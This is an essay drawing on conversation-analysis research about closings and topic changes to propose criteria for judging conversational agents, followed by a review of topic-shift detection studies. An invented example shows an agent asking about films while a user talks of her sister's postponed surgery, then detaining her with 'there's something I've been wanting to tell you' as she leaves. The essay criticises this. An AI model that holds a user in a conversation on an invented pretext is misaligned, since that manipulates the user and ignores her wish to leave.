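Later research on calls to doctors' surgeries supports this. Elizabeth Stokoe (2021), in *Conversations, and how we end them*, reproduces a call in which a receptionist says "Okay then" and "Thank you" while the caller is still trying to check an appointment. "That's the sixteenth?" the caller asks. The receptionist confirms the date and adds the time, ten past eleven. The caller repeats the time and only then joins in the closing. Patients also reported lower overall satisfaction with surgeries where receptionists, rather than callers, tended to start the closing.

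The correlation doesn't show that hurried endings made patients unhappy, because those surgeries may have had other faults. The transcript suggests how they could, since the caller had to push past the closing to get the information they had called to get. When receptionists confirmed the date and time without being asked, they and the caller ended the call together and satisfaction was higher. Trainers have since used the finding with receptionists.

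Shorter conversations with an agent are not always better. Signing off before the user has confirmed an answer can be as badly timed as continuing to talk after the user has what they came for.

### Late topics and reopened closings

A closing can be as short as two "okay"s and two "bye"s, but people often also make or repeat arrangements ("See you Wednesday"), restate why they called, or say thank you. Most of this material comes from earlier in the conversation. Schegloff and Sacks describe the closing as a section of its own, in which participants don't expect new topics.

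New topics can still come up during the closing. Sometimes an arrangement reminds somebody of something else, and the new topic fits in the usual way. Otherwise speakers tend to mark it. In one call, apparently to a radio station, a caller asks about a price and says "Okay, thank you", and the other person replies "Okay, dear". The caller then says, "Oh, by the way", and adds that they like the new programming. The other person asks them to write and tell a Mister Fairchild. After some laughter and another "Okay?" and "Okay", they say goodbye.

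"By the way" is a misplacement marker, like the one that introduced a late name on the plane. According to Schegloff and Sacks, listeners normally use a remark's position to work out why the speaker is making it, and the phrase signals that they shouldn't do so here. It apparently also gives the speaker permission to make the remark out of place.

Contrast marking is less obvious. In one conversation, two people have been making long arrangements to meet, and one has just told the other not to bother preparing food. After a pause of 1.2 seconds, the same speaker says, "I *did* wanna tell you", stressing "did". The stress contrasts what follows with the unspoken assumption that there was nothing more to tell. The speaker explains that they hadn't wanted to say it the night before because the other person had company, and then says that Ada has died.

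Raising a new topic during a closing regularly makes it seem like an afterthought, which can help someone who doesn't want it to seem like the reason for the call. The speaker had Ada's death in mind throughout the business of lunch and coffee but held it back until the closing. An agent that treated late topics as minor, or rushed them because the user had begun to leave, would sometimes mishandle the most important thing the user had to say.

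Therapists regularly have to end a session on time whether or not the patient has finished. Dittmann (2016), in *Moving closer*, analysed all 28 session endings in one short course of psychotherapy from the 1980s. In the twelfth session, the therapist has started to end the session when the patient brings up loss of self-esteem. The therapist gives a quiet "mh", doesn't explore the subject, and links the patient's words to things the two of them can examine, so that the session can end with the topic still open.

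In nine of the sessions, extra material of this kind lengthened the closing. In six others, talk continued after the goodbyes. Four of those six were among the first nine sessions and one was among the next nine. Compact endings rose from two in the first nine sessions to seven in the last nine before the final one. The patient and therapist may have learned to end sessions together, but with only one pair, it is equally possible that they were running out of urgent things to discuss.

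A conversation can still continue just after someone says goodbye. In a footnote, Schegloff and Sacks describe a call in which one person says "bye bye" and, after a one-second pause, the other says "Hello?" instead of returning the goodbye. The first person answers "Yeah?" After more hesitation, the person who said "Hello?" explains that they had nothing in particular to say and just for a second "didn't feel like hanging up". People who reopen a conversation have to begin a new closing before they leave, rather than just say goodbye again.

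Schegloff and Sacks acknowledge limits to their account. Most of their recordings are of telephone calls, where ending the conversation also ends the contact. People who share an office or a living room can let talk lapse and resume it later without a closing. They also had no material on how people use posture, glances or a step towards the door.

### Whether conversations end when people want them to

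Two people who hang up together have solved the closing problem, but they may not have stopped when either of them wanted to. Mastroianni, Gilbert, Cooney and Wilson studied this in *Do conversations end when people want them to?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. Mastroianni later retold the paper for general readers under the same title.

The researchers first surveyed 806 people online about their most recent in-person conversation. They asked how long it had lasted, and whether and when the respondent had felt ready for it to end. Only 17% said it ended when they first felt ready, while 48% said it went on too long and 34% had never felt ready for it to end. On average, conversations were seven minutes longer or shorter than people wanted. Most respondents were talking to people they knew well, so awkwardness with strangers can't explain the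 result.

The survey had two weaknesses. Something outside the conversation, such as a boss or a long flight, might have determined when a conversation ended, and the researchers heard from only one of the two people. They therefore paired 366 people in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each pair could talk about anything for between one and 45 minutes. Other tasks would fill the rest of the hour, so nobody could leave early by ending the conversation.

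Of the 183 pairs, 57 talked until the researchers stopped them at 45 minutes. The main analysis left these pairs out, though including them didn't change the results. Among people who ended their own conversations, 16% said the conversation ended when they wanted, 52% would have liked to stop sooner, and 31% wanted to continue. The average gap between when people wanted to stop and when they did was again seven minutes, or 46% of the conversation. Only 30% of conversations ended when at least one of the two people wanted them to.

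The figure that made headlines was even lower. The Harvard Gazette (2021) reported that, in a study of 932 conversations, only about 2% ended when both people wanted them to. The 932 include 806 survey responses and 126 laboratory pairs who ended their own conversations. Only the pairs could supply both people's answers, and 2% of 126 is two or three conversations, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The 30% figure is more reliable and still low enough to support the same point.

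The researchers found that the average person wanted to talk slightly longer than they did, although more people said "too long" than "too short". Many journalists instead reported that conversations go on too long. Mastroianni also distrusts the average, because people who wanted to leave earlier were recalling a moment in the conversation, while those who wanted to continue were guessing how much longer they would have liked to talk, and their guesses had almost no upper limit.

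The mismatch arose partly because the two members of a pair wanted to stop at times that differed by ten minutes on average, so at least one was bound to be disappointed. They also couldn't easily compromise, because their guesses about when the other wanted to leave were off by nine minutes on average. In an interview for Science Friday's *When Is It Time To Say Goodbye?* (2021), Mastroianni attributed these wrong guesses less to poor perception than to how well people hide a wish to leave. They hide it from strangers out of politeness and from people they love out of kindness.

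Mastroianni compares a conversation to a motorway with widely spaced exits. Nobody can politely leave in the middle of someone else's story, so people either stay longer than they wanted or leave too early. The exits resemble the places Schegloff and Sacks describe. An article in The Conversation (2021) called the 2% figure "in a sense, cause for celebration", because in the other 98% of conversations, people cooperate until they can part without offence.

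Closing a conversation takes cooperation, which surely accounts for some of the delay. Stokoe prints a call in which a father tells his daughter, who lives in residential care, that he is going to get on now and will be there the next morning. They talk for another 45 seconds before he tries again, then exchange several more endearments before hanging up. But a closing of a minute or two is much shorter than the average gap of seven minutes, so people must also have been waiting for a chance to begin closing, or missing the chances they had.

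In 10% of the laboratory pairs, both people wanted to continue and had time to, but the conversation ended anyway. Mastroianni suspects that at least one of them thought the other wanted to go. Schegloff and Sacks write that a closing begins when the speakers do not "care or choose" to go on. These pairs did not choose to go on, although both people wanted to. An exchange of "okay"s, in which each person passes up the chance to say more, is therefore good evidence that both are cooperating in an ending, but much weaker evidence that either has had enough.

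### What the reports of wanting to stop can show

Schroeder (2021), in *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor*, asks whether the wish to leave might pass, since boredom can give way to interest. The researchers had met the same objection and ran a further study, in which 91% of the people who had felt ready to leave at some point said they kept feeling that way until the end. Schroeder also suggests that people who leave when they want to might have gained more by staying. The study can't rule this out, because it measured what people wanted, not what would have benefited them.

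Stokoe objects that the researchers asked people about their conversations afterwards but did not analyse the conversations themselves. Strangers in a laboratory are also talking because a researcher has asked them to, which gives them a different stake in how the conversation goes. In her view, transcripts often make it easy to see where somebody wants to finish, because that person replies late or minimally, or starts to close the conversation. Mastroianni, who recorded and watched the laboratory conversations, doubts that any such sign exists. People look away and say "wow" for many reasons, and someone who says "it's been great talking to you" may have wanted to leave long before, or may not want to leave yet.

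The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. In 90% of the pairs, both people agreed on who had made the first move towards ending, so the move was clear to them, but making it brought people no closer to the ending they wanted. A transcript can show when a person started to leave, as with the receptionist's "Okay then", but not how long they had wanted to. Stokoe suggests having participants mark the moment they wanted to leave on a transcript of their own conversation, which would test how long people usually wait before they start to leave.

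She also thinks that asking who wanted what misses the purpose of a call like the one between Sue and her father, who show affection by taking so long to say goodbye. This is a fair point about families, but it is harder to apply to an agent, which could draw out a goodbye in the same words whether or not the user welcomed it.

An agent that learned to end conversations as people do would therefore not reliably end them when its users wanted. It would learn to wait for a polite exit and to guess at wishes that people are good at hiding. It might also be slow to stop when a user plainly says they are leaving, since people often stay after saying so. In the ratings, people whose conversations ended too soon for them were as happy as those whose conversations ended on time, and both groups were happier than people who had wanted to leave earlier. If the same holds for talk with machines, ending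 a conversation a little too soon is a smaller mistake than prolonging it.

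## Whether findings about human talk can set standards for a machine

Even if copying people's habits would not reliably give users the ending they want, recordings of human talk could still provide tests for judging an agent. Conversation analysts have found which topic moves people treat as needing an explanation, and a judge can ask whether an agent's move would need one too.

| Criterion | Test | Finding behind it |
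| --- | --- | --- |
| Placement | Is a new topic due at this point? | Unconnected topics tend to come after an opening, after a finished topic, or as a closing begins |
| Fit | Does the move connect with what the user has said? | People hold matters back until they follow from someone else's remark |
| Marking | If it doesn't connect, does the agent show that it knows? | Speakers introduce out-of-place remarks with phrases like "by the way" |
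| Uptake | Does the agent drop a topic that the user has declined or answered minimally? | A topic proffer leaves the other person free to turn it down |
| Closing | Does the agent respect a bid to leave? | "I've got to go" doesn't invite a new topic |

This set of standards is new. The analysts who reported these findings described talk without grading it, and someone else could draw a different set from the same work.

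Designers have made their own lists, though for other purposes. *Does Conversation Analysis Have a Role in Computational Linguistics?* (Hirst, 1991) reviews a book of papers on the subject, including one by David Frohlich and Paul Luff about the Advice System, a program that answered questions about British welfare benefits. Frohlich and Luff allowed three kinds of utterance (questions, statements and answers) from two speakers, which gives 36 possible pairs of consecutive utterances, and they used findings about turn-taking to rule out ten or eleven. Under one rule, speakers could not follow their own question with a statement. Hirst thought this too strict, since a client might well say, "Can I get disability benefits? I broke my arm at work last week." Rules of this kind govern the order of utterances and don't address whether a topic is appropriate.

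Moore and Arar's *Conversational UX Design* (2019) is broader. Reeves (2022), in *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as an attempt to turn work inspired by conversation analysis into a design framework. A designer would use such a framework to plan what a system does, whereas the five criteria are for judging a move an agent has already made.

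### One conversation and five tests

Suppose a user tells an agent that the hospital has postponed her sister's surgery again. The agent says that the waiting must be awful and adds, "By the way, seen any good films?" She answers, "Not really." The agent asks, "What about series?" She writes, "I've got to go, dinner's burning," and the agent replies, "Before you go, there's something I've been wanting to tell you." This invented exchange can show whether the five tests give different answers, though it isn't evidence of how people talk.

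The film question comes in the wrong place. People often start unconnected topics at the opening of a conversation, but the user has already used that position to bring up the surgery, which may be why she opened the app. One sentence of sympathy doesn't finish that subject. She said "again", so she could talk about at least one earlier postponement, and she hasn't yet said how her sister is taking it.

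The question also fails on fit, but a small change would fix it. If the agent had asked whether the sisters had anything good to watch while they waited, the move to films would have followed from the postponement.

Shared words are a poor test of whether turns fit together, as the exchange about the son and the dog showed. *LLMs and the Human Condition* (2024) gives another example, in which a mother quizzes her child on capital cities while the child asks for food. Their turns look unconnected, but English speakers can follow the exchange because they can tell what each person wants. By contrast, "What about series?" follows neatly from a question about films but has nothing to do with anything the user wanted to discuss.

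"By the way" passes the marking test because it acknowledges that the question is out of place. But it doesn't give the user a chance to finish what she was saying, even if one could argue from Schegloff and Sacks's account of such markers that it excuses the bad placement. The caller who said "by the way" to the radio station had already got the price and said thank you, so the compliment about the programming didn't cut anything short.

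Olguín mentions that speakers also mark digressions by asking permission or apologising. The agent could have asked whether the user wanted to talk about the surgery or would prefer a distraction. This would have marked the possible change of topic and let her decide whether it was time for one.

"Not really" is harder to judge. Yang explains Schegloff's finding that refusing a request tends to lead to more talk, while granting it usually settles the matter. Topic proffers work the opposite way, so accepting one leads to more talk and declining one tends to end the exchange. On that account, the agent should have stopped after "Not really".

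However, people do sometimes ask once more, and someone who gives a short answer may be hoping for another question. Asking one is a small fault at most. The agent's worse mistake was to try television when films didn't interest her, instead of going back to the surgery. A workable test might allow one more attempt and treat a second flat answer as a refusal, but the designer would have to choose that limit, because the recordings don't supply one.

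The agent's last turn handles the closing badly. The user has said she must leave because her dinner is burning, which would justify interrupting almost anything, and the agent's reply makes it harder for her to go. Schegloff, in *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of “Coherence” in Talk-in-Interaction* (1990), describes utterances that prepare for another action, such as an announcement, and call for a response before it comes. The agent's reply is one of these, so the user must either ask what the agent has to tell her or ignore it.

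In one of the recordings, a speaker said "I *did* wanna tell you" late in a conversation, then reported that Ada had died. The agent's wording is almost the same, so a judge has to look at what comes next. The speaker had serious news and a reason for having held it back. If the agent has no news, it has invented a reason to keep the user there. If it had given her the wrong date for the surgery a few minutes earlier, it should give her the right one before she leaves, without first announcing that it has something to say.

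### Whether topic is what holds talk together

Schegloff's article also raises a problem for the whole list of tests. Four of the five concern topics, but he argues that conversations often hold together because of what people are doing, whatever they are talking about.

His example is a 1974 telephone call between two teenagers, Bonnie and Jim. Bonnie asks Jim for a favour, and he says it depends on what it is. She asks whether his mother told him she had called the other day. His mother hadn't. Bonnie says she did call, and that she was wondering if he would lend her his gun. She means a BB gun, preferably a really long one. Jim asks why, and jokes that she is going to shoot her mother. She explains that she is doing a pantomime in her drama class to a record from *Annie Get Your Gun*. He asks whether she will perform in front of the whole school, whether she is a good actress and how she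 came to be Annie. While she is still explaining, he says, "Yeah, you can use it."

Schegloff explains that Bonnie's request in this call is pending until Jim consents. Jim has made his answer depend on why she wants the gun, so the talk about school drama belongs to the request even when the gun is no longer mentioned. Someone who only listed the call's subjects would see it wander from a phone message to guns to school drama, and would find no reason for Jim's consent. Goodwin (1995), in *The Negotiation of Coherence within Conversation*, likewise analyses talk that changes topic markedly but stays coherent because one person is pursuing a course of action and another is countering it.

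Bonnie's question about Jim's mother looks like an interruption, yet she didn't introduce it with "by the way". Schegloff thinks she didn't need to, because she had placed it precisely. It came straight after the mention of a favour, which let Jim understand that her earlier call had been about the favour too. Judges should therefore ask for a marker such as "by the way" only when a move really is out of place. Otherwise they would penalise good moves like Bonnie's and encourage agents to overuse the phrase.

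Another of Schegloff's doubts about topic is that when people in a conversation name their topic, they are usually doing something else by naming it. Sacks discussed a case in which someone told a newcomer, "We were in an automobile discussion," which both restarted the topic and invited the newcomer to join in.

Yang replies that Schegloff's case for putting action first rests on a single call, and that it is probably uncommon for nearly a hundred lines of talk to separate a request from its answer. People also visibly work to start a topic, leave it, or return to it after an interruption, so topics matter to them and not only to analysts. An account based on sequences of actions can explain how a topic proffer gets a topic started, but not how the talk stays coherent afterwards, as Schegloff acknowledged in his later book.

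A single call can show that topic and action sometimes diverge, which was one of Schegloff's main points, but not which of them matters more in general. That probably depends on the kind of talk. If a user has asked an agent for help with a difficult email to her landlord, questions about the landlord's temper belong to the task. If she only wants company, there may be no request to answer, and Yang's argument is stronger.

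The fit test should count a move as fitting if it either helps with what the user is trying to do or follows from what she is talking about. The film question meets neither condition.

In the call, Jim had to answer the question about his mother before he knew anything about a gun. Schegloff warns against using later parts of a conversation to interpret earlier ones, because the speakers hadn't reached them yet. Evaluators of agents should therefore hide the rest of the transcript when they judge placement and fit, and read on only to judge uptake.

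Bonnie also misunderstood Jim when he asked, "What gun?" He wanted to know which of his guns she meant, but she thought he was denying that he had one and took this as a refusal. An agent could make the same mistake if it counted every short reply as a refusal of its topic.

### Whether conversational rules can become program rules

Graham Button, who with Casey had described the devices for starting topics, objected to any attempt to turn such findings into programs. In *Going up a blind alley* (1990), he directed this objection at the Advice System and another project in the same book. Hirst quotes the argument at length and replies to it.

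Button held that a computer's rules cause its behaviour, whereas people use the rules of conversation as resources. Hirst illustrates this with a case from Heritage. Suppose there is a rule that people greet only their acquaintances, and a man at an office greets a newly hired colleague. He is probably using the rule to treat the newcomer as an acquaintance, rather than breaking it.

A reply can also change what an earlier turn counts as. "Can you tell me how to get to your place by bus?" may be a request for directions or a hint that the speaker would like a lift, and the other person's answer helps to settle which. Button thought that a program with the rule "after a question comes an answer" could not cope with this. Likewise, if the user had answered the film question with "God, yes, distract me," the question would have turned out to be a kindness.

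Button also argued that the rules are incomplete. The rules of turn-taking, for instance, don't specify how to recognise a point where the speaker might change, so people have to work it out each time.

Hirst was "at a loss to see the contradiction" between using rules as resources and running them on a computer. A program can store rules as facts to reason with, and choose one for the effect it will have. Hirst added that a reply can turn an earlier remark into a question only if people already expect answers to follow questions, so the rule Button rejected seems necessary. Heritage had compared the incomplete rules of conversation to laws, which judges must interpret when a new kind of case comes up, but Hirst pointed out that AI researchers were already building programs that reason from past cases. Still, Hirst was not impressed by most of the systems in the book and allowed that Button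 might turn out to be right.

Chapman (1992), in *Computer Rules, Conversational Rules*, agreed with Button that existing systems turned social norms into something else, because their rules were written into the program and the program could not break them. But Chapman didn't think this showed that a computer could never converse. He compared the rules of conversation to a rule of Ethernet, a way of connecting computers, that only one machine may transmit at a time. No machine contains this rule, and none could enforce it alone, since none can detect in advance when another will start. When two transmit at once, they detect the collision and send their messages again. The rule still applies when the machines break it, as rules of conversation do. Chapman thought the hard part was giving such a rule the force of a social norm, so that a speaker who broke it might have to explain why.

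Fordham and Gilbert (1995), in *On the nature of rules and conversation*, argued that Button understood computing too narrowly. A grammar uses rules very differently from a neural network, whose "micro-rules" are nothing like written instructions. Later chatbots built on neural networks support this reply, because they learn from large amounts of text and don't need a written rule for when to say "by the way".

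Reeves (2019), in *Conversation considered harmful?*, doubts that pattern matching can overcome the difficulty Button raises, because an utterance becomes a question only through the way other people treat it. On this view, talking machines take turns without the mutual understanding that makes an exchange a conversation.

A judge can decide that the film question came too soon without settling this dispute, because the decision doesn't depend on whether the agent understood anything and the criteria don't have to be programmed. But Button's point about incompleteness also applies to judges. No list can cover every place where a new topic is due, so the criteria work better as questions to consider than as a checklist.

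Users' replies may not be a reliable way to decide doubtful cases, because people are very good at making sense of what they hear. Hirst describes an experiment by Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions and received random answers. The students sometimes changed their minds about what they had been asking so that the answer would make sense. Users may interpret an agent's responses just as generously.

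### From what people do to what an agent should do

People often say "um", but that doesn't mean an agent should. The findings behind the criteria are better candidates for standards because they concern rules that people hold one another to. Chapman gives the example of shaking hands when introduced. Anyone can decline, but the other person may then think them rude, so the rule applies even to those who break it.

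Before we can use a norm from human talk as a standard for agents, we also need to believe that it protects something users want when they talk to a machine. In most cases it is easy to say what that might be. A user may want to finish what she was saying, help choose the subject, and leave when she needs to. Marking a topic change saves her from looking for a connection that isn't there.

The Advice System shows what happens when designers copy a practice without asking what it is for. People usually pass up a chance to continue before they say goodbye, and Frohlich and Luff turned this into a requirement. Clients had to decline at least one opportunity to go on before they could stop, while the system could offer more information and encourage further questions. A button labelled "I HAVE TO GO" shortened the procedure.

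In human conversation, the step before goodbye helps anyone who still has something to bring up. In Frohlich and Luff's system, a client who had finished didn't get this benefit and had to do extra work to leave. They had not yet tried the system on real users when they wrote, so they couldn't say whether clients minded.

Imitating people can also make a machine worse at its job. Hirst reports an experiment by Pirkko Raudaskoski with a telephone message service. An experimenter secretly or openly stood in for the speech recogniser, typing in what callers said and reading the system's replies back to them.

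When the system failed to understand a caller, it asked the kinds of questions people ask. One caller wanted to leave a message for Eve saying that Judy was at home. The system asked, "Do what?", and the caller repeated the message. She then believed she had left it, although the system had understood nothing. Raudaskoski concluded that in such cases a computer should make clear exactly what it has failed to understand, rather than imitate people.

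An agent could ask the user outright whether she wants to keep talking about a topic, such as her sister. A friend who kept asking this would seem odd, but the question may suit an agent that can't hear her voice.

### Where an agent differs from a human speaker

People in a conversation have other things to do. A caller may remember dinner plans or worry about tying up the other person's phone. An agent has no competing plans, and arguably no wishes to weigh against the user's, so the closing test is stricter for an agent than for a friend. A friend who has something to add as the conversation ends has some claim to another minute, while an agent usually has one only if the user would benefit.

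Users can also mention their plans early. Schegloff and Sacks note that someone may begin a call with "I'm just leaving to see the doctor, but I wanted to ask you", which gives them a reason to end it later. An agent should keep the conversation short after an opening like this, without waiting for a second hint.

An agent also probably lacks mentionables, things it has been wanting to tell someone, because a typical chatbot does nothing between messages. It may still have something worth saying, such as a correction or a reminder the user asked for. A sensible test is whether the user would want to hear it if she knew what it was.

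How well a new topic fits the conversation matters more for an agent than for a person, who may suddenly ask about films because they saw a good one last night.

Users may switch topics or leave abruptly. Reeves's 2019 paper cites studies of voice assistants in which people treated the device differently from the other people in the conversation and took on the work of fitting its output into their talk. Reeves recommends "conversation-sensitive design", which means designing systems to fit into and around human conversation instead of trying to give them conversational abilities.

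If users don't hold agents to the norms of conversation, there may be no norms for an agent to break, which is a serious difficulty for the argument from enforcement. But obligations can be one-sided, so the criteria can apply to the agent even if the user ignores all of them. People hang up on a recorded menu without saying goodbye, for example, but still resent one that keeps them on the line. If a user drops a subject halfway through and types an unrelated command, the agent should respond to the command.

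In text, it can be hard to tell when a user has finished a turn. Hirst observed in 1991 that computer users ended a turn by pressing the return key, and that neither side could interrupt the other. Frohlich and Luff tried to improve on this by letting users choose a full stop to end their turn or an ellipsis to keep it. An ordinary chat window has only a send button. A user who sends the news about her sister's surgery may already be typing the next sentence, so an agent that replies with a new topic risks cutting her off.

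Typed words also lose their pitch and stress. Schegloff and Sacks describe someone who is waiting to take a lift down, learns that it is going up, pauses and says, "I guess I *will* wait." The stress reveals that this person had thought of going along for the ride. A typed "Not really" looks the same whether the user is bored, upset or trying to remember a film. Judges should therefore be less confident about uptake in text than in a recording.

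Norms may also vary between cultures. Hirst records a disagreement about the turn-taking model, one of the best-known findings in the field. Deirdre Boden claimed that it held up across a range of languages and cultures, while Stephen Levinson cited a claim that it does not hold in Burundi. If researchers disagree about turn-taking, designers shouldn't assume that rules about topics are the same everywhere.

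Whether a topic is appropriate also depends on the setting. A question about films would be strange from a benefits adviser at almost any point, but a companion app could ask it on many evenings without seeming odd. Schegloff (1999), in *Discourse, pragmatics, conversation, analysis*, discusses how forms of talk differ in their organisation and notes that researchers have questioned whether ordinary conversation is the fundamental form.

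Some talk doesn't divide into separate conversations. A chat thread that stays open for months is more like talk in a shared living room than a telephone call, so a placement test based on telephone calls would be too strict for it. If the user came back two days later, the agent could reasonably ask about films, though it would be better to ask about her sister first.

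## How reliably people and models identify topic changes

Before two judges can debate whether an agent's question about films came too soon, they have to agree that it changed the topic. That is easy when the conversation jumps from surgery to films, but harder when a family's conversation moves gradually from garlic to carrots to glasses. If careful judges often disagree about such cases, any score based on their answers will depend on who the judges are.

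Cohen's kappa measures how much more two judges agree than they would by chance. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two people each mark 20 out of 100 turns as topic changes. If they placed their marks at random, they would agree on about 68 turns, mostly because both leave most turns unmarked. If they agree on 84, that is 16 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 32 more, so kappa is 0.5. At that level of agreement, only 12 of each person's 20 topic changes match the other's.

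### Agreement on where topics change

Analysts often rely on intuition to find topic changes. Riou (2015), in *A Methodology for the Identification of Topic Transitions in Interaction*, argued that this can work if they take precautions, such as measuring agreement with a second coder. Amoyal and Priego-Valverde (2019), in *Smiling for negotiating topic transitions in French conversation*, applied Riou's method to two conversations between students and set it out in five steps:

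1. Identify the topic under discussion.
2. Find the boundary where one person starts a different topic.
3. Check whether the other person accepts the new topic.
4. Check whether a marker introduces it.
5. Record whether the marker is verbal.

In the example, two students have been discussing an assigned text when one asks, "then, what would you like to talk about?" The other suggests a course on semantics, so the change counts as accepted, and "then" is its verbal marker. The third step resembles the uptake criterion, and the last two resemble marking.

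Amoyal and Priego-Valverde found 28 topic changes but give no agreement figure for them. The kappas they report, 0.87 and 0.89, measure how well two coders agreed on the intensity of the students' smiles.

In *Transitioning to a new topic in American English conversation*, Riou (2017) divided six fifteen-minute conversations between friends or relatives into 2,606 of the small units from which speakers build turns, and judged that 212 of them started a new topic. A second coder, who didn't know which cues Riou was studying, independently coded two of the conversations. Agreement between the two coders was good (kappa = 0.73), but it was measured on only half an hour of talk.

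Two other studies used Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between American strangers who chose from a list of suggested topics. In *An Empirical Study of Topic Transition in Dialogue*, Soni, Spillane and colleagues (2021) annotated 215 of these calls but checked agreement on only five, where kappa was 0.64. Konigari, Chand and colleagues (2021) also reported a kappa of 0.64 in *Topic Shift Detection for Mixed Initiative Response*. Their annotators labelled each utterance in 74 calls as major topic, minor topic or no relevant topic ("off-topic"). Most disagreements were about whether a digression was minor or off-topic, so the annotators could apparently tell that the talk had moved but disagreed about how far.

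Agreement was lowest on the material most like a chat with an agent. For *TIAGE*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2021) had two annotators label each of the 7,861 turns in 500 typed conversations between people playing assigned characters. Kappa was 0.479, close to the value in the invented example above.

*When F1 Fails* (Coen, 2025) suggests that because topics often change gradually and large topics contain smaller ones, two annotators can disagree when one divides the talk more finely. Coen cites a 2012 study in which agreement was low overall but much higher for the most prominent breaks. The film question would be a prominent break, so judges would probably agree about moves like that more often than these averages suggest.

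### Cues that a new topic is starting

Riou tested whether three cues distinguish units that start a new topic from units that continue the old one: questions, discourse markers such as "well" and "anyway", and a wide pitch range (in the top quarter for that speaker). The analysis covered 450 units with measurable pitch, 175 of which started a new topic.

The odds that a unit started a new topic were 4.6 times higher if it was a question, 4.0 times higher if it had a wide pitch range, and 2.5 times higher if it began with a discourse marker. Units with two kinds of cue had 13.6 times the odds of units with none. Units with all three had 21.4 times the odds, but with so few cases, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 5 to 145.

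About one topic change in six had none of these cues. In one recording, Pam gasps loudly in the middle of her partner's sentence, which makes it clear that something new is coming. Her partner asks "what", and Pam says that their daughter asked her about Santa Claus that day.

A well-marked topic change can also go badly. Jim and a companion have been talking about DNA research when Jim says, "well I hope they use fractals", with a wide pitch range. He overlaps with the companion's turn, so he tries again by asking whether the companion is familiar with fractals. The companion answers "unhunh" and asks, "in biology research?", so Jim has to explain the connection. His remark had two of the typical cues, but the companion did not take it up readily, and it was unclear how it fit the conversation.

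These cues also occur in cases the marking criterion doesn't cover. For example, "so" often introduces a topic that fits the conversation. Counting discourse markers would therefore be a poor way to check whether an agent signals an abrupt topic change. Judges of typed chat also can't use pitch, one of the two strongest cues.

### Detecting a change

Detecting a topic change, producing a smooth one and judging whether one was appropriate are separate tasks. Most progress has been in detection. Researchers usually score detection by precision (the share of flagged changes that are real) and recall (the share of real changes that the model flags). F1 combines the two into a number between 0 and 1.

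Soni and colleagues reported a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.50 for one classifier on Switchboard. They averaged the scores for changes and continuations, so a program that never flagged a change would also have a recall of 0.50, because it would recognise every continuation and no changes. Given its high precision, the classifier must have flagged changes very rarely and missed nearly all of them.

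They also reported results for a different model from the one that reached 91% precision. It had 68% precision on Switchboard and 78% on ten conversations from another collection, Topical-Chat. The later version, Soni, Spillane and colleagues (2022), also titled *An Empirical Study of Topic Transition in Dialogue*, leaves out the Topical-Chat test.

Konigari and colleagues did better, with 84% precision and 72% recall, but on an easier problem. They merged the minor and off-topic labels, so their model only had to distinguish the major topic from everything else.

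In 2021, a model could detect topic changes on TIAGE about as well as a person. Given both the conversation so far and the next reply, it had an F1 of 0.682, compared with 0.644 for one human annotator scored against another.

Large language models have since done slightly better. In *Def-DTS*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise the turns around each utterance, classify what the utterance was doing, and infer from that whether the topic had changed. This method reached an F1 of 0.699 on TIAGE, compared with 0.185 for a plain prompt. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.485, and the kappa between human annotators was 0.479. Of the 105 topic changes it missed, it had classed 47 as developing the current topic, and people might well disagree about that distinction too.

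Small differences between such scores are weak evidence that one system is better than another. Lee and colleagues report an F1 of 0.576 for the 2021 detector on TIAGE, while Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 0.066 in *CobSeg*. Coen found that changing how readily a system marks a boundary affected the score more than switching to another system. A system can therefore score higher by marking about as many topic changes as the annotators did, even if it places them no more accurately.

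Artificial conversations also make topic changes look easier to detect than they are. The model that Sun and colleagues trained scored 0.984 on a collection made by joining unrelated dialogues end to end, but 0.544 on TIAGE.

In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) also joined conversations together, then asked ten language models whether the user had switched topics. OpenAI's o3 had an F1 of 0.97 on factual questions and answers but 0.76 on personal chat. Adding a phrase that signalled the switch raised the personal chat score to 0.86, so marking helps models as well as people. Most models were worse at detecting switches later in a conversation. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

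A model can also detect a topic switch but fail to set the old topic aside. GPT-4o mini detected most of the switches in personal chat but treated earlier turns as relevant at every one of them. An agent with this problem could detect that a user has moved from her sister's surgery to a recipe and still bring the surgery into its answer.

Mackenzie, Shah and Frenett (2026), in *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models*, found that language models can divide text other than dialogue by topic better than earlier methods, though not yet reliably. For ordinary chat, disagreement among annotators is the harder limit. Once a model agrees with annotators as well as they agree with each other, a higher score may only mean that it has learned the habits of one group of annotators.

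### Producing a smooth change

For *One-turn Topic Transitions for Open-Domain Dialogue*, Sevegnani, Howcroft and colleagues (2021) gave crowdworkers a sentence from one speaker and a topic that the other speaker wanted to reach, and asked them to write a link between the two. To get from seafood to a weakness for candy, one worker asked whether the first speaker might enjoy Swedish fish, a candy. The resulting dataset, OTTers, contains 4,316 such links.

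Other crowdworkers compared links from OTTers with topic changes from the character-based chats used to build TIAGE. They judged the OTTers version less abrupt for 44 of 49 topic pairs. People can evidently tell which of two links is smoother.

Agreement was weaker on how a sentence linked the two topics. Two of the researchers sorted a sample into types, such as sentences that connect the topics and sentences that only acknowledge the old topic before starting the new one. They agreed 71% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.34. Nearly 80% of the sentences were the connecting type, so the two researchers could agree often without making fine distinctions.

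Earlier models struggled to move between topics. When asked to get from farming experience to being a mother, GPT-2 wrote, "I am a lot of cooking." A system that also used a database of common-sense connections did better, writing, "My mom taught me how to grow vegetables." Current chatbots rarely write sentences as broken as GPT-2's, so fluency is no longer the main difficulty.

Raters can also judge the links between topics in finished dialogues. In *DocTalk* (2025), raters counted the topic shifts that seemed illogical or incoherent, and the score was the proportion of shifts that seemed neither. This score comes close to the fit criterion, but a logical shift can still interrupt someone.

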